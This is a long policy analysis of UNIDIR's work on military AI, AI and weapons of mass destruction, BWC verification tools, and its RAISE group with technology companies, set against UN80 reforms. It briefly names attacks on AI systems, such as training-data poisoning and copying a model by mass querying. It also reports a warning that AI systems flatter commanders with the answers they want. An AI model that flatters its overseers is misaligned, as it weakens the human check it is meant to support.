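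UN80 also reopened the question of where UNIDIR belongs. In May 2025, PassBlue (2025), a news site about the UN, published a list of reform options that included merging UNIDIR with UNITAR, where it had begun. Guterres chose UNODA instead, and by November this was part of an action plan that, according to Global Issues' *UN presents UN80 Initiative Action Plan, setting coordinated path for system-wide reforms* (2025), contained 87 actions in 31 work packages.

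UNODA and UNIDIR formed a joint task force in January 2026 to work out the details. It recommended that they coordinate their research and policy planning, share operational support and strengthen their external communications. They would start with coordination and pilot projects in 2026 and 2027, then move to "a more integrated model from 2028 onward". UNIDIR's trustees endorsed the plan in June as practical and feasible, but also discussed the risks to the institute's independence.

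Shared support staff would save money and should do little harm to the research. Joint planning is riskier because it could give UNODA a say in what UNIDIR studies, much as an earmarked donation does for a donor. It could also get findings to diplomats while they are still negotiating, which was Guterres's reason for proposing the move. The task force believes the new model fits within UNIDIR's existing statute. If so, the two bodies can probably introduce it without a General Assembly vote, and governments that value UNIDIR's autonomy would have no obvious opportunity to object.

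UN News' *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 the Assembly approved a full merger, in which UNITAR absorbs the UN System Staff College. The vote was 132 to 4 with one abstention, after states had rejected a Russian proposal to postpone it. *Первое объединение структур стартовало в ООН в рамках реформы по повышению эффективности*, by the Kazakh news agency Kazinform, calls this the first merger that the Assembly has approved under UN80. It names two other mergers still under study, neither of which involves UNIDIR or UNICRI.

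UNICRI's future is still undecided. In his September 2025 plan, Guterres argued that merging UNICRI with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime would place its expertise within a global network, but he did not explain how the UN would protect its research independence. He also acknowledged that member states would have to decide on most of the plan's changes. A merger would give UNICRI's staff new managers, but they would still have to find donors for work on AI or CBRN materials unless the UN's regular budget covered it.

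## UNIDIR's studies of AI and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

UNIDIR has written a good deal about how armed forces use AI and much less about how AI might help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. Its main study of military AI, from July 2025, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a single text box. Since late 2025 the institute has done more on biology, mostly through meetings with outside experts.

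### Two programmes and what falls between them

UNIDIR (2026) says its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme works to prevent the development, spread and use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while its Security and Technology Programme analyses new technologies to reduce their risks and make use of their benefits. A study of how AI might help someone make a nerve agent could therefore fall under either programme.

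In practice the technology team has taken on most of the AI work. It studies autonomous weapons, military decision-making and cyberattacks, and runs the institute's AI conference. The weapons team works mainly through treaties. According to UNIDIR, in 2025 the team analysed how nuclear-armed states perceive risk, supported talks on the BWC, prepared for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and identified opportunities and challenges from new technologies, especially AI. But UNIDIR's online catalogue lists five publications by the team between mid-February and the end of 2025, and none has AI in its title.

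UNIDIR labels some of its work "Cross-Programme", including *Cyberbiosecurity: A Matter of International Peace and Security?*, which it published in September 2025. Cyberbiosecurity means protecting biological laboratories, and the data and machines they depend on, from cyberattack. An intruder might steal the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus or switch off the alarm on a freezer. The subject requires knowledge of both hacking and germs, so a team that specialises in only one could not easily cover it alone. UNIDIR has also studied the impact of AI on the Middle East, as part of a separate project on making the region free of weapons of mass destruction.

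Civilian AI is a larger gap. Studies of military AI do not cover a private citizen who gets advice on a toxin from a commercial chatbot, and the treaties cover this case only indirectly, through national law.

UNIDIR now has a project, the Science and Technology Watchtower, that could fill this gap. It draws on several programmes to give early warning of technical developments that might affect security. UNIDIR has used it for a series of meetings on new technologies and the BWC, including two on AI.

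### The 2025 road map on military AI

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which let governments and others share their views on the benefits and risks. The following July, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) brought together UNIDIR's research on the subject and proposed ten steps for governments. Diplomats could use it in the talks that followed the resolution.

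The road map is a desk study, based mostly on UNIDIR's own work. Its list of selected publications consists of 18 UNIDIR works and one outside paper, which two of the road map's six authors wrote. Some of the earlier works report on consultations with governments in different regions, and others on discussions with companies, academics and civil society. Much of the evidence behind the road map, which describes itself as "evidence-based", is what officials and experts told UNIDIR.

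They define the military domain by what armed forces do, which varies between countries. It can include war, counter-terrorism, border security and disaster relief. AI can help with all of these by sorting intelligence, suggesting plans to commanders, steering uncrewed vehicles or predicting when a truck will break down. Under this definition, a terrorist who uses a commercial model matters mainly as a threat that armed forces have to prepare for.

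Persi Paoli and colleagues added the box on weapons of mass destruction "for the sake of completeness". On nuclear weapons, they report that most of the debate concerns command, control and communications, and that secrecy makes any detailed discussion partly speculative. Pressure is growing on nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of these systems or limit its use there. Several nuclear-armed governments have said publicly that they do not intend to use AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. A smaller body of research covers how AI might help monitor and verify agreements and how it could affect the nuclear supply chain.

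Those declarations may cover less than they seem to, because decision-making is only one part of command and control. A government could reserve the decision for its president and still let an AI system filter the sensor data the president relies on.

The road map discusses technical problems that help explain why this would be dangerous, although it does not apply them to nuclear weapons in detail. AI systems learn from data, and relevant military data may be scarce or biased. The problem is extreme for nuclear warning because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Designers would have to train and test a system partly on simulations, and it might respond unpredictably to something the simulations left out. Its operators may also trust it too much or too little. Petrov was right to distrust his computer in 1983, but an officer used to reliable AI advice might find it harder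 to do the same.

According to the paper, discussion of AI and chemical and biological weapons still focuses on early research, such as the discovery of new agents. The paper adds that AI could also help people produce materials or information for such weapons and speed up the spread of false claims about them. A fabricated video of a gas attack, for example, might provoke retaliation or make people doubt a real attack later. The paper describes the research and production uses as distant from military operations, though militarily significant in principle.

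This is a fair summary of the debate, but the road map does not explain how, or how much, AI would help with production, which Blum considers the harder stage. It therefore gives diplomats little information about the size of the problem.

The paper gives more space to escalation. It warns that rival states may deploy systems that react to each other in microseconds, so that a crisis worsens before commanders can negotiate or intervene. Some analysts call this a "flash war". The paper describes it as plausible, and more so now that AI agents can carry out a series of tasks without supervision, but presents no simulation or near miss that would show how likely it is. The risk depends largely on how much authority governments give to software. Automatic systems that move drones or jam signals could start such an exchange, but a missile force that waits for a human order would not join in at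 the same speed.

A slower route to escalation seems more relevant to nuclear weapons. An AI system that only gives advice might recommend a more aggressive response than a human staff would, or commanders might misread its recommendations. This could happen even if every government kept its promise to leave nuclear decisions to people. Another concern in the paper is that competition will push armed forces to adopt AI before they have tested it properly.

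The paper mostly uses "proliferation" to mean the spread of AI itself. Armed groups can adapt commercial and open-source tools, and as military AI systems become more common, some will reach the illegal market. The paper therefore calls for armed forces to control a system throughout its life, including when they retire it. Apart from the few lines in the box, it does not examine whether AI would help another state or group acquire a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

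The first of the ten steps is a regular UN process on military AI. Governments could use it to agree on principles, turn these into voluntary norms, develop confidence-building measures, involve companies and researchers, and train officials. Two steps concern regional organisations, which the authors encourage to set their own guidelines and compare notes with other regions. The remaining seven are for national governments:

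- write a strategy on AI in security and defence
- set up bodies to review AI projects, including their legality
- keep logs, report malfunctions and hold commanders responsible
- improve the quality and security of data
- manage each system from design to retirement
- train military personnel
- revise military doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement

None of the ten is specific to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The closest is a suggestion that civilian and military agencies form joint working groups to anticipate dual-use problems and develop safeguards against misuse. A government could have such a group follow AI models that design molecules or proteins. The authors do not propose this or ask governments to test commercial models for dangerous knowledge.

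The national steps are practical, and a defence ministry could adopt most of them on its own. The international steps are harder. The road map acknowledges that states disagree about the benefits and risks of military AI and that the political climate hinders all disarmament talks. It also calls for companies to have a permanent place in UN discussions. Microsoft, which funds the programme behind the road map along with seven governments, might well welcome that. The argument for it is still sound, because companies build much of the technology and the road map would include academics and civil society too.

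### How a confidence-building measure would work

A confidence-building measure is a step a state takes to make its behaviour easier for others to understand, so that they are less likely to mistake a harmless activity for a threat. It usually does not limit weapons.

UNIDIR linked the idea to AI in 2023, when Ioana Puscas published *AI and International Security*, a study of the risks intended as groundwork for such measures. Persi Paoli and colleagues, including Puscas, rely on it for their account of flash wars and arms races and for a list of attacks on AI systems. Some attacks degrade performance, for example by corrupting training data or overloading the system with requests that look legitimate. Others extract private data, or copy a model by sending it many queries.

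The last of these matters for chemical and biological weapons. A company may check its customers before letting them use a model that designs proteins, but a thief who copied the model could use it without any checks.

UNIDIR followed Puscas's study with *Confidence-building measures for Artificial Intelligence* in July 2024 and her introduction to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in November. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite the introduction on the use of language models in command systems and on the models' ability to produce disinformation in bulk, but not on whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

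The road map suggests four kinds of measure for military AI, each described in a line or so. States could exchange information voluntarily, notify each other of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, set up joint groups of technical experts, or report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

Suppose state A plans an exercise in which an AI system will direct a hundred uncrewed aircraft near its border with state B. Three weeks beforehand, A's defence ministry sends a notice to B's defence ministry, with a copy to the regional security organisation. The notice gives the dates, the area, and the number and type of aircraft. In it, A declares that the aircraft will carry no live weapons and that a human operator can stop the exercise at any time. A also gives a telephone number that an officer will answer throughout the exercise.

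When B's radar picks up a large formation moving in unusually close coordination, B's officers can compare it with the notice. If the time, place and numbers match, they have a reason not to put their forces on alert. If some aircraft stray across the announced boundary, they can call A before deciding what the crossing means.

The notice would prove very little about the AI. B could confirm by radar that the flights took place as announced, but not whether software or people directed them, or whether the operator could have stopped them. The notice also would not rule out a surprise attack, since A could announce an exercise as cover for one. The measure works best between governments that do not want a war and are afraid of starting one by mistake.

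A promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions is even harder to verify. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let rivals inspect their command systems, and engineers could later change the software without any change visible to satellites. Rivals can therefore treat the promise only as evidence of a government's stated policy. It can still be useful at home, because parliaments can ask about it and officials can cite it when rejecting a risky purchase.

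UNIDIR already runs a modest form of voluntary information exchange, the AI Policy Portal, which gathers national, regional and international policies on military and security uses of AI. According to the Geneva Internet Platform, UNIDIR built the portal to support transparency and confidence-building. UNIDIR reports that the portal and its cyber equivalent together had more than 60,000 views in 2025. Visitors can read what a government has published about its AI policy, but they cannot tell from it whether the country's armed forces follow that policy.

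### AI and the ban on biological weapons

UNIDIR's work on AI and weapons of mass destruction has grown most in biology. The weapons team was already studying how governments might check compliance with the BWC. In 2024, it published *Options for BWC verification*, *The focus and function of BWC verification* and a study of voluntary peer review among the treaty's members (UNIDIR, 2025). It addressed AI directly in a November 2024 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on how the technology might affect the treaty.

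UNIDIR has given chemical weapons less attention. Neither its 2024 list nor its online catalogue for 2025 includes a title on AI and chemical weapons, and Blum knew of no public study on the subject in January 2025. UNIDIR's planned work on the CWC is about industry inspections.

UNIDIR has long been interested in how the BWC should keep up with science. The treaty's members have no standing group of scientists to advise them on what new technologies mean for it, and UNIDIR published a study of possible arrangements in June 2021. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, cited that study in its report on a simulation of such a group. Using AI as a test case, the participants discussed its possible effects on biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two smaller groups. They informally endorsed a report but did not attempt any recommendations.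 The exercise showed that experts could discuss AI in this format and approve a common text, though agreeing on what governments should do would have been a harder test.

UNIDIR and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, a small team at UNODA that serves the treaty's members, now run online briefings for diplomats. According to UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, the briefings should turn technical trends into policy options and help prepare a more structured review of science under the treaty.

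Two of the sessions dealt with AI. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes the November 2025 session, in which four outside experts discussed what AI tools that design molecules and organisms can do, how people might misuse them and how governments are responding. The February 2026 session was about the most advanced general-purpose models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) lists speakers from the EU's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge. They discussed risk-based rules, early oversight, international cooperation and how to preserve the peaceful uses of biotechnology.

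Both sessions lasted an hour and a half and dealt with civilian AI, an exception to UNIDIR's focus on armed forces. The diplomats heard from eight speakers who study or regulate frontier models, none of whom came from a company that trains them.

In August 2026 UNIDIR and the support unit held two longer discussions in Geneva, alongside a meeting of the working group on strengthening the BWC. The first was about scientific advice (UNIDIR, 2026). Speakers pointed to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. The proposal for the BWC combines a body open to all members with a smaller committee that would write the reports. Speakers agreed that both should only advise. They also thought that a report can be more useful if it openly records disagreement, which is good advice for a subject on which AI researchers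 and biosecurity specialists disagree so much.

The second discussion covered practical tools, two of which involve AI directly. The VERIBIO project, run by two universities in Hamburg, is studying how to monitor industrial bacteria cultivation without exposing trade secrets. Its researchers use an AI model that recognises the normal pattern of measurements for a bacterial strain. The model raises an alarm if the measurements depart from that pattern, which could mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that produces a harmful agent.

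An alarm would give inspectors a reason to look, but it would not prove a violation, because a contaminated tank or a faulty sensor might also produce unusual measurements. If a plant grew 1,000 legitimate batches a year and the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would get about ten false alarms a year. Because real violations are so rare, most alarms would probably be false, and a government would need a second method to check them before it accused anyone. The research is at an early stage.

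RAND, an American research organisation, presented the other AI project. Its Risk Index Observatory grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, by how much risk they pose. This should help governments identify the few dangerous tools early without interfering with other research.

Researchers from VERTIC, which specialises in treaty verification, and King's College London used a method from nuclear inspections to map the steps by which a state might get from acquiring a pathogen to having a weapon, and identified what an outsider could observe at each step. They then tested how well various forms of monitoring would detect these signs, including the declarations that BWC members already exchange as confidence-building measures, and found important gaps. These gaps suggest caution about similar measures for AI, because declarations miss a good deal even for pathogens,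 which at least require laboratories and equipment that someone might notice.

SIPRI (2026) has looked at related uses of AI in preventing the spread of biological weapons, including monitoring laboratory activity, deciding which goods need an export licence and handling the reports that states submit.

It is uncertain whether governments will create a system that could use any of these tools. In 2025 the BWC working group moved from general debate to drafting, but SIPRI reports that procedural deadlocks at the end of the year prevented it from adopting a final substantive report. The United States has meanwhile encouraged other countries to join its own AI-based verification initiative. AI can help inspectors find suspicious activity, but governments have not agreed to have inspectors for the BWC.

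### How strong the evidence is

UNIDIR relies on other people's measurements of what AI can do. It mentions no tests of AI models in its account of each programme's work in 2025. The road map cites earlier studies and consultations, and the tools at the August meetings came from RAND, universities and other organisations.

Consultations are good evidence of what governments might accept, which is much of what UNIDIR's readers need to know, but poor evidence of how AI systems behave. Officials and experts can all share a mistaken impression of the technology, especially when it changes quickly. The road map's advice to keep logs and train officers is less affected by such mistakes, since it would be sensible whatever current models can do. But the right policy on chemical and biological weapons depends on whether AI helps mainly with ideas or also with production, so a mistake there would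 matter a great deal.

UNIDIR does collect new data in other fields. In 2025 it surveyed more than 6,700 people for its project on how fighters leave armed groups. Dangerous biological tests on AI models require specialised staff and strict security, so UNIDIR can't reasonably be expected to run them, but it could compare the tests that developers and government institutes already run. It could explain to diplomats, in a short guide, which model the testers examined, what task they set, and whether people did better with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

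UNIDIR could also test its claims about escalation. It plans to simulate nuclear crises to see which measures reduce the risk, though it does not mention AI in describing these simulations. It could give some participants advice from an AI system and others the same information without AI, then compare how quickly each group escalates. A few such exercises would not reveal the probability of a real war, but they would be better evidence than an untested scenario.

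### The balance between military AI and civilian misuse

UNIDIR's publication titles give a rough measure of its priorities. Its online catalogue lists 54 different titles dated from 18 February to 29 December 2025. A complete official list is available for 2024.

The count includes any title that contains "artificial intelligence", "AI", "large language models" or "autonomous weapon systems". Joint publications and translations count once. A title goes under military AI if it also refers to the military, defence, war or autonomous weapons.

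| Subject, judged by title alone | 2024, official list | 2025, online catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 7 | 4 |
| AI and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Other misuse of civilian AI | 0 | 0 |
| AI and another security subject | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

The four military titles from 2025 are the road map, a briefing note for states, and two papers on autonomous weapons and the laws of war. The other two titles from that year cover space security and the UN's agenda on women, peace and security. The only 2024 title on weapons of mass destruction is the *Bulletin* article.

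The figures for 2025 are incomplete. UNIDIR reports 132 publications for that year, including 21 translations. If it used the same counting method as in 2024, the total also includes journal articles, commentaries and book chapters, some of which may deal with AI and biology. The paper on cyberbiosecurity and another on biosecurity education may discuss the misuse of AI, although their titles do not mention it. Even if both do, papers on military AI would still outnumber them four to two. The count also excludes meetings, including the two briefings on AI and the BWC.

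The imbalance is understandable. Military AI is the subject of the 2024 General Assembly resolution and of the summits on its responsible use, for which UNIDIR has held regional consultations. Civilian misuse has no comparable diplomatic process to create demand for studies, except to some extent the BWC talks. UNIDIR's priorities for 2026 continue the pattern, since its main new project on AI governance is a framework of responsible behaviour for companies that supply AI to armed forces.

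## UNIDIR's meetings with technology companies

Since 2024 UNIDIR has met technology companies mainly through the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a group of experts it started with Microsoft. RAISE has led to two public conferences and a plan for industry guidelines. Most of this work concerns AI in armed forces, so it has given companies few chances to discuss how a private user might get help with a chemical or biological weapon from a commercial model.

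### How RAISE works and who belongs to it

The group first met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Participants reviewed how armed forces and security agencies use AI, then chose six subjects for further work. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy brief by Afina and Persi Paoli, set out the results ahead of a government summit on responsible military AI in Seoul that September. According to the brief, the meeting concentrated on military uses because diplomacy had the most momentum there. UNIDIR intended RAISE to gradually take up wider security questions.

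They argue that companies belong in the group because much of the research and investment in military AI is private. They also argue that companies benefit, since taking part affirms a firm's commitment to responsible innovation, which should increase trust among shareholders, users and policymakers. A critic might answer that the firm can gain this trust before it has changed anything.

UNIDIR's web page about the group, *RAISE*, invites interested people to get in touch but does not explain how the institute selects members. Taking part implies no particular position on security or defence, so a Russian academic and a Dutch diplomat can both belong without appearing to approve of each other's governments. Members may keep their names off the public list, and some have.

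UNIDIR has not published a confidentiality rule for RAISE as a whole. The brief on the Bellagio meeting attributes no view to any participant. For a separate meeting with companies in 2026, UNIDIR used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

Six of the 26 people on the public list work for companies, two of them for Microsoft and one each for Fujitsu, Hitachi, Cassi AI and Advai. Two work for government ministries, in the Netherlands and Kenya. Four come from UNIDIR, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The other 14 are researchers, most of them at universities and think tanks, in countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

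Some members fit more than one of these labels. The Fujitsu member also belongs to the Japan Defence Technology Foundation, and the Hitachi member holds a university post. Pak Shun Ng is listed as a fellow of a Singapore university, but he spoke for Singapore's defence ministry at UNIDIR's 2025 conference. Some members may therefore be closer to a government or a supplier than their labels indicate.

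Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, though some of the unlisted members might. If one of these companies takes part in secret, outsiders cannot ask what it contributed or whether it acted on what it heard.

Both Microsoft members work on digital diplomacy. They can explain the company's policies and relay messages to it, but colleagues who test its models would have to answer questions about how well a model refuses to help with a toxin. No job title on the list refers to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The group is much better equipped to discuss rules for military AI than chatbot misuse.

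### The six priority themes

The Bellagio meeting produced a long list of recommendations, many of them for further studies, guidelines or new platforms for discussion. The table summarises them by theme. None mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the last column shows where they might fit.

| Theme | Main proposals | Nearest link to chemical, biological or nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
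| Knowledge base | A lexicon of terms and a taxonomy of risks, both regularly updated | The taxonomy could include misuse of AI for such weapons |
| Trust-building | Red lines, legal guidance and ways to check compliance | A red line could cover AI in nuclear decisions |
| Human element | A study of people's role at each stage, training, a network of scientists | Human control of nuclear forces |
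| Data practices | Standards for data, repeated legal and human rights reviews | Dangerous biological or chemical data in training sets |
| Life-cycle management | Guidelines for buying systems and for retiring them | Careless transfer of old systems |
| Destabilization | A study of causes and responses, safeguards on technology transfer, norms for states and companies | Malicious groups that acquire military AI |

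In the brief, as in UNIDIR's 2025 road map, "proliferation" means the spread of AI itself. Afina and Persi Paoli worry, for example, that an owner might get rid of an outdated military system by passing it to someone irresponsible.

Destabilization is the theme that could most easily include weapons of mass destruction. Participants recognised that it extends beyond the military and that people in many regions share some fears about it. The brief suggests that governments might find consensus, or at least a shared understanding, by discussing such "nightmare scenarios". That seems right, particularly for chemical and biological weapons, since most states have already agreed to ban them.

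On the theme of trust, participants wanted red lines based on evidence and warned against "exaggerated fears or dread risks". A dread risk is a rare catastrophe that frightens people more than its likelihood would justify, and biological attack is a common example. The warning is sensible, but the group would find it hard to apply here, because judging whether a fear is exaggerated requires knowing how models perform in tests, and the developers hold many of those results.

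Talks between experts from China and the United States show why the knowledge base theme matters. The delegations were confused for some time because Chinese has a single term for both "AI safety", which usually refers to accidents and unintended behaviour, and "AI security", which usually refers to attack and misuse. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment and understand it differently. In 2024 UNIDIR undertook to lead the work on a lexicon, which it still described as a future product in June 2026.

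UNIDIR ran a public RAISE workshop in June 2025 (summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, 2025). Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer who studies AI, warned there that AI systems tend to give people the answers they want to hear. A commander under pressure, including one in nuclear command, might take such an answer as confirmation. Keeping a human in charge would then be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the software would have influenced the judgement meant to check it.

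### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, with a programme based mainly on the six themes. More than 500 people attended in person and about 6,000 online. According to TRANSCEND Media Service's *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence*, over 50 experts spoke. UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quotes Gosia Loy, then co-deputy head of UNIDIR, as saying at the conference that it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset.

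The conference had a wider range of participants than RAISE, but the people involved overlapped. All five people who judged outsiders' proposals for the conference programme are on the RAISE list. The judges, who included Michael Karimian of Microsoft, served in an independent capacity. Microsoft helped fund the programme that organised the event, and Advai, which also has a member in RAISE, gave the conference additional support.

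Both companies and Comand AI had speakers on the panel that opened the second day. *Benchmark I*, by Afina and Mannsperger, records what they said. Karimian argued that systems need a measurable standard of reliability before anyone deploys them. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, said that models gain unexpected abilities as developers add data and computing power, which makes failures and security risks hard to predict. This applies to biology and chemistry, where a developer may learn only after training that a model can give useful advice on a dangerous procedure.

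Arnault Valli of Comand AI discussed how the meaning of "responsible AI" changed when armed forces adopted the term. Civilian developers had put more weight on privacy, social welfare and the ability to explain a result, while the defence community stressed reliability, safety and control. A company could therefore call a system responsible because it works as ordered, even if a human rights lawyer might object to what it was ordered to do.

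Weapons of mass destruction came up at the conference mostly when the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign ministry established in 2023, presented its research. The commission had studied AI in nuclear command and control, and the concern that large language models might help weapons of mass destruction spread. The UNIDIR note on governance covers this in part of one paragraph, which is its clearest reference to civilian models and weapons of mass destruction.

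Joon Baek of Columbia University gave a short talk on what managers of AI could learn from the nuclear age. *Benchmark III* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) uses the talk to explain why the comparison is limited. States could restrict nuclear weapons because building them requires scarce materials and large plants, and testing them leaves physical traces. Software and data are easy to copy, and an AI system leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors might need source code, training data and records of use to verify a promise about AI.

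In the same discussion, they write that the most capable models run on widely available hardware and that barriers to entry are low. This is true for someone who downloads and adapts an open model, but much less true for a company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, because training requires very large numbers of advanced chips. *Benchmark I* points out that only a few manufacturers make these chips, which have serial numbers and already fall under export controls. Because few companies can train frontier models, a forum on AI and security could in principle bring most of them together, which makes their absence from the RAISE list more serious.

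The two notes belong to a series of three that UNIDIR issued before its second conference, more than a year after the first. UNIDIR's *Benchmark II* (2026) covers the technology, including dual use and testing. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo contributes the most useful idea in the series, arguing that any rule requiring human involvement should specify its purpose, the kind of involvement and when it must happen. Otherwise nobody can check whether a government or company has followed the rule.

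Her test would improve the promises governments have made about nuclear weapons. Governments would have to name the stages at which a person must judge the evidence, as well as who gives the final order.

The second conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, again in Geneva and online. Microsoft co-sponsored it, according to UNIDIR (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, opened the event, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, was then interviewed, according to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026*. UNIDIR says the conference "reached" more than 320,000 people worldwide but does not explain how it counted them, so the figure cannot be compared with the previous year's 6,000 online participants.

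Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* summarises the programme. The first day dealt with the technology, including biased algorithms, dual-use systems, AI agents and testing for defence. The second day covered applications, weaknesses in infrastructure, the role of investors and cooperation with industry. The final sessions covered accountability and how AI relates to existing disarmament arrangements. Chemical and biological weapons would fit under dual-use systems or disarmament, but the summary lists no separate session on them.

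Governments discussed military AI in Geneva that same week, at an exchange UNODA held from 15 to 17 June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, three human rights campaigners, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), report that the discussions covered nuclear powers and chemical and biological weapons, but that most of the big technology companies working with armed forces did not actively participate. UNIDIR's difficulty in attracting the largest companies may therefore have less to do with RAISE than with how little a company gains from answering diplomats' questions.

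Joris and colleagues also question the distinction between military and civilian AI, on which most of UNIDIR's work with companies depends. Armed forces often use general-purpose models that companies built for civilians, and the same suppliers sell to both markets. Joris and colleagues are concerned mainly with privacy and other rights in war, but their argument applies equally to dangerous biological knowledge, since a model sold to civilians still contains that knowledge.

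### The proposed framework for suppliers of military AI

In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to write a set of voluntary guidelines, the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. In a report on the summit, UNIDIR (2026) described this as the launch of "a practical and actionable set of voluntary guidelines". By August, UNIDIR had published no provisions, and its web page on the subject had not changed since February.

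On that page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, UNIDIR calls the framework "proposed" and asks for contributors. The guidelines are for companies that work on military AI, and should also help governments decide what to expect from a supplier. UNIDIR plans to write them with governments, academics, civil society and industry, and to base them on international law and existing initiatives such as RAISE.

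UNIDIR says the company decisions that matter most are how to design a system, which data to use, how to test it, and how to maintain and support it after deployment. It has not yet specified what companies should do at any of these stages. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, one of its sources, give some indication. Under these principles, a company should identify, prevent and reduce the harm it may cause, and account for it, in its own operations and business relationships.

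Alexi Drew of the Red Cross committee, another RAISE member, made more specific recommendations at the 2025 workshop. She said developers should build the requirements of the laws of war into a system from the beginning. During validation, they should check whether it works where the buyer will use it, because a system may fail in a different setting. Once it is in use, operators need to understand its limits. If the framework adopted her approach, a company that had tested a surveillance system in one country would have to test it again before selling it for use in another.

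The 2024 brief adds a retirement stage, which the framework page does not mention. A supplier might have to tell the buyer when a system has become unreliable and help take it out of service. This would make the framework more useful against proliferation, though still only the proliferation of military AI.

UNIDIR has not announced any endorsements of the guidelines. It names three contributors, Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and each has at least one representative on the RAISE list. Other contributors have chosen not to be named. Contributors help write the guidelines but do not have to endorse or follow them. This probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also means that being named as a contributor is not evidence of better conduct.

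The published description contains nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. Before the launch, UNIDIR and the human rights office held a private meeting with company representatives attending the summit. The participants discussed "misuse pathways" among other things, but UNIDIR has not published which ones. The framework would also exclude some of the most relevant firms. For example, the guidelines would not apply to a company that sells a molecule-design model only to drug makers, even if a customer could use the model to design poisons, because the company does not supply armed forces.

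UNIDIR could extend the framework without giving up its military focus. It might ask any supplier of a general-purpose model to test for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, tell the buyer the test results, and restrict who can use the riskiest functions. Armed forces would have their own reason to want this, to keep soldiers or intruders from getting such knowledge from their systems.

Voluntary guidelines are a reasonable place to start when governments agree on little. At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 80 states signed a list of recommendations (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). But in *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger of UNIDIR conclude that voluntary disclosure and self-reporting may not be enough, because confidentiality clauses prevent researchers in Latin America from finding out what companies develop for armed forces there.

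Governments could give the framework some force by writing the guidelines into defence contracts, so that a supplier that ignored them might lose a sale or have to pay compensation. The human rights organisation Privacy International argues in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law already binds those who develop and use military AI, in peace as well as war. On this view, guidelines help only if they explain what the law requires, and they do harm if companies treat them as a substitute for it.

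### What the Centre of Excellence adds

On 17 June 2026, the day before the second conference, UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The centre brings together the institute's existing AI work and is meant to continue between summits and UN meetings. In *A new home for AI governance* (2026), a UNIDIR interview for the launch, Giacomo Persi Paoli listed biosecurity and proliferation among the centre's research priorities and promised more engagement with industry, especially with those who develop and deploy AI.

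This agenda is broader than RAISE's. The centre's website lists weapons of mass destruction and counter-proliferation as part of UNIDIR's focus on AI and global security, alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. Persi Paoli also observed that many of the best methods of testing AI and managing its risks come from outside the security field, and he wants the centre to connect the two communities. Frontier developers have much of the experience with these methods, which gives UNIDIR a good reason to approach them about civilian models.

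The centre has an advisory council and a Forum that is open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. A developer that does not want to join a group on military AI could take part in the Forum without much commitment. However, companies are unlikely to describe a failed safeguard to an audience that anyone can join.

So far the centre has the same staffing gap as UNIDIR's earlier AI work. The website lists eight team members, all from the Security and Technology Programme. One also works for another programme, but none is from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. That programme's specialists could still contribute to individual projects, but a study of AI and biological weapons would need them from the start to judge which of a model's answers would help an attacker.

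### The case for and against a small group with a corporate partner

Privacy is the main argument for a group like RAISE. Company staff can discuss a near miss more freely if competitors and reporters will not quote them, and academics from rival states can explore a compromise that their governments have not approved. Privacy also matters in discussions of chemical and biological weapons because a detailed public account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same.

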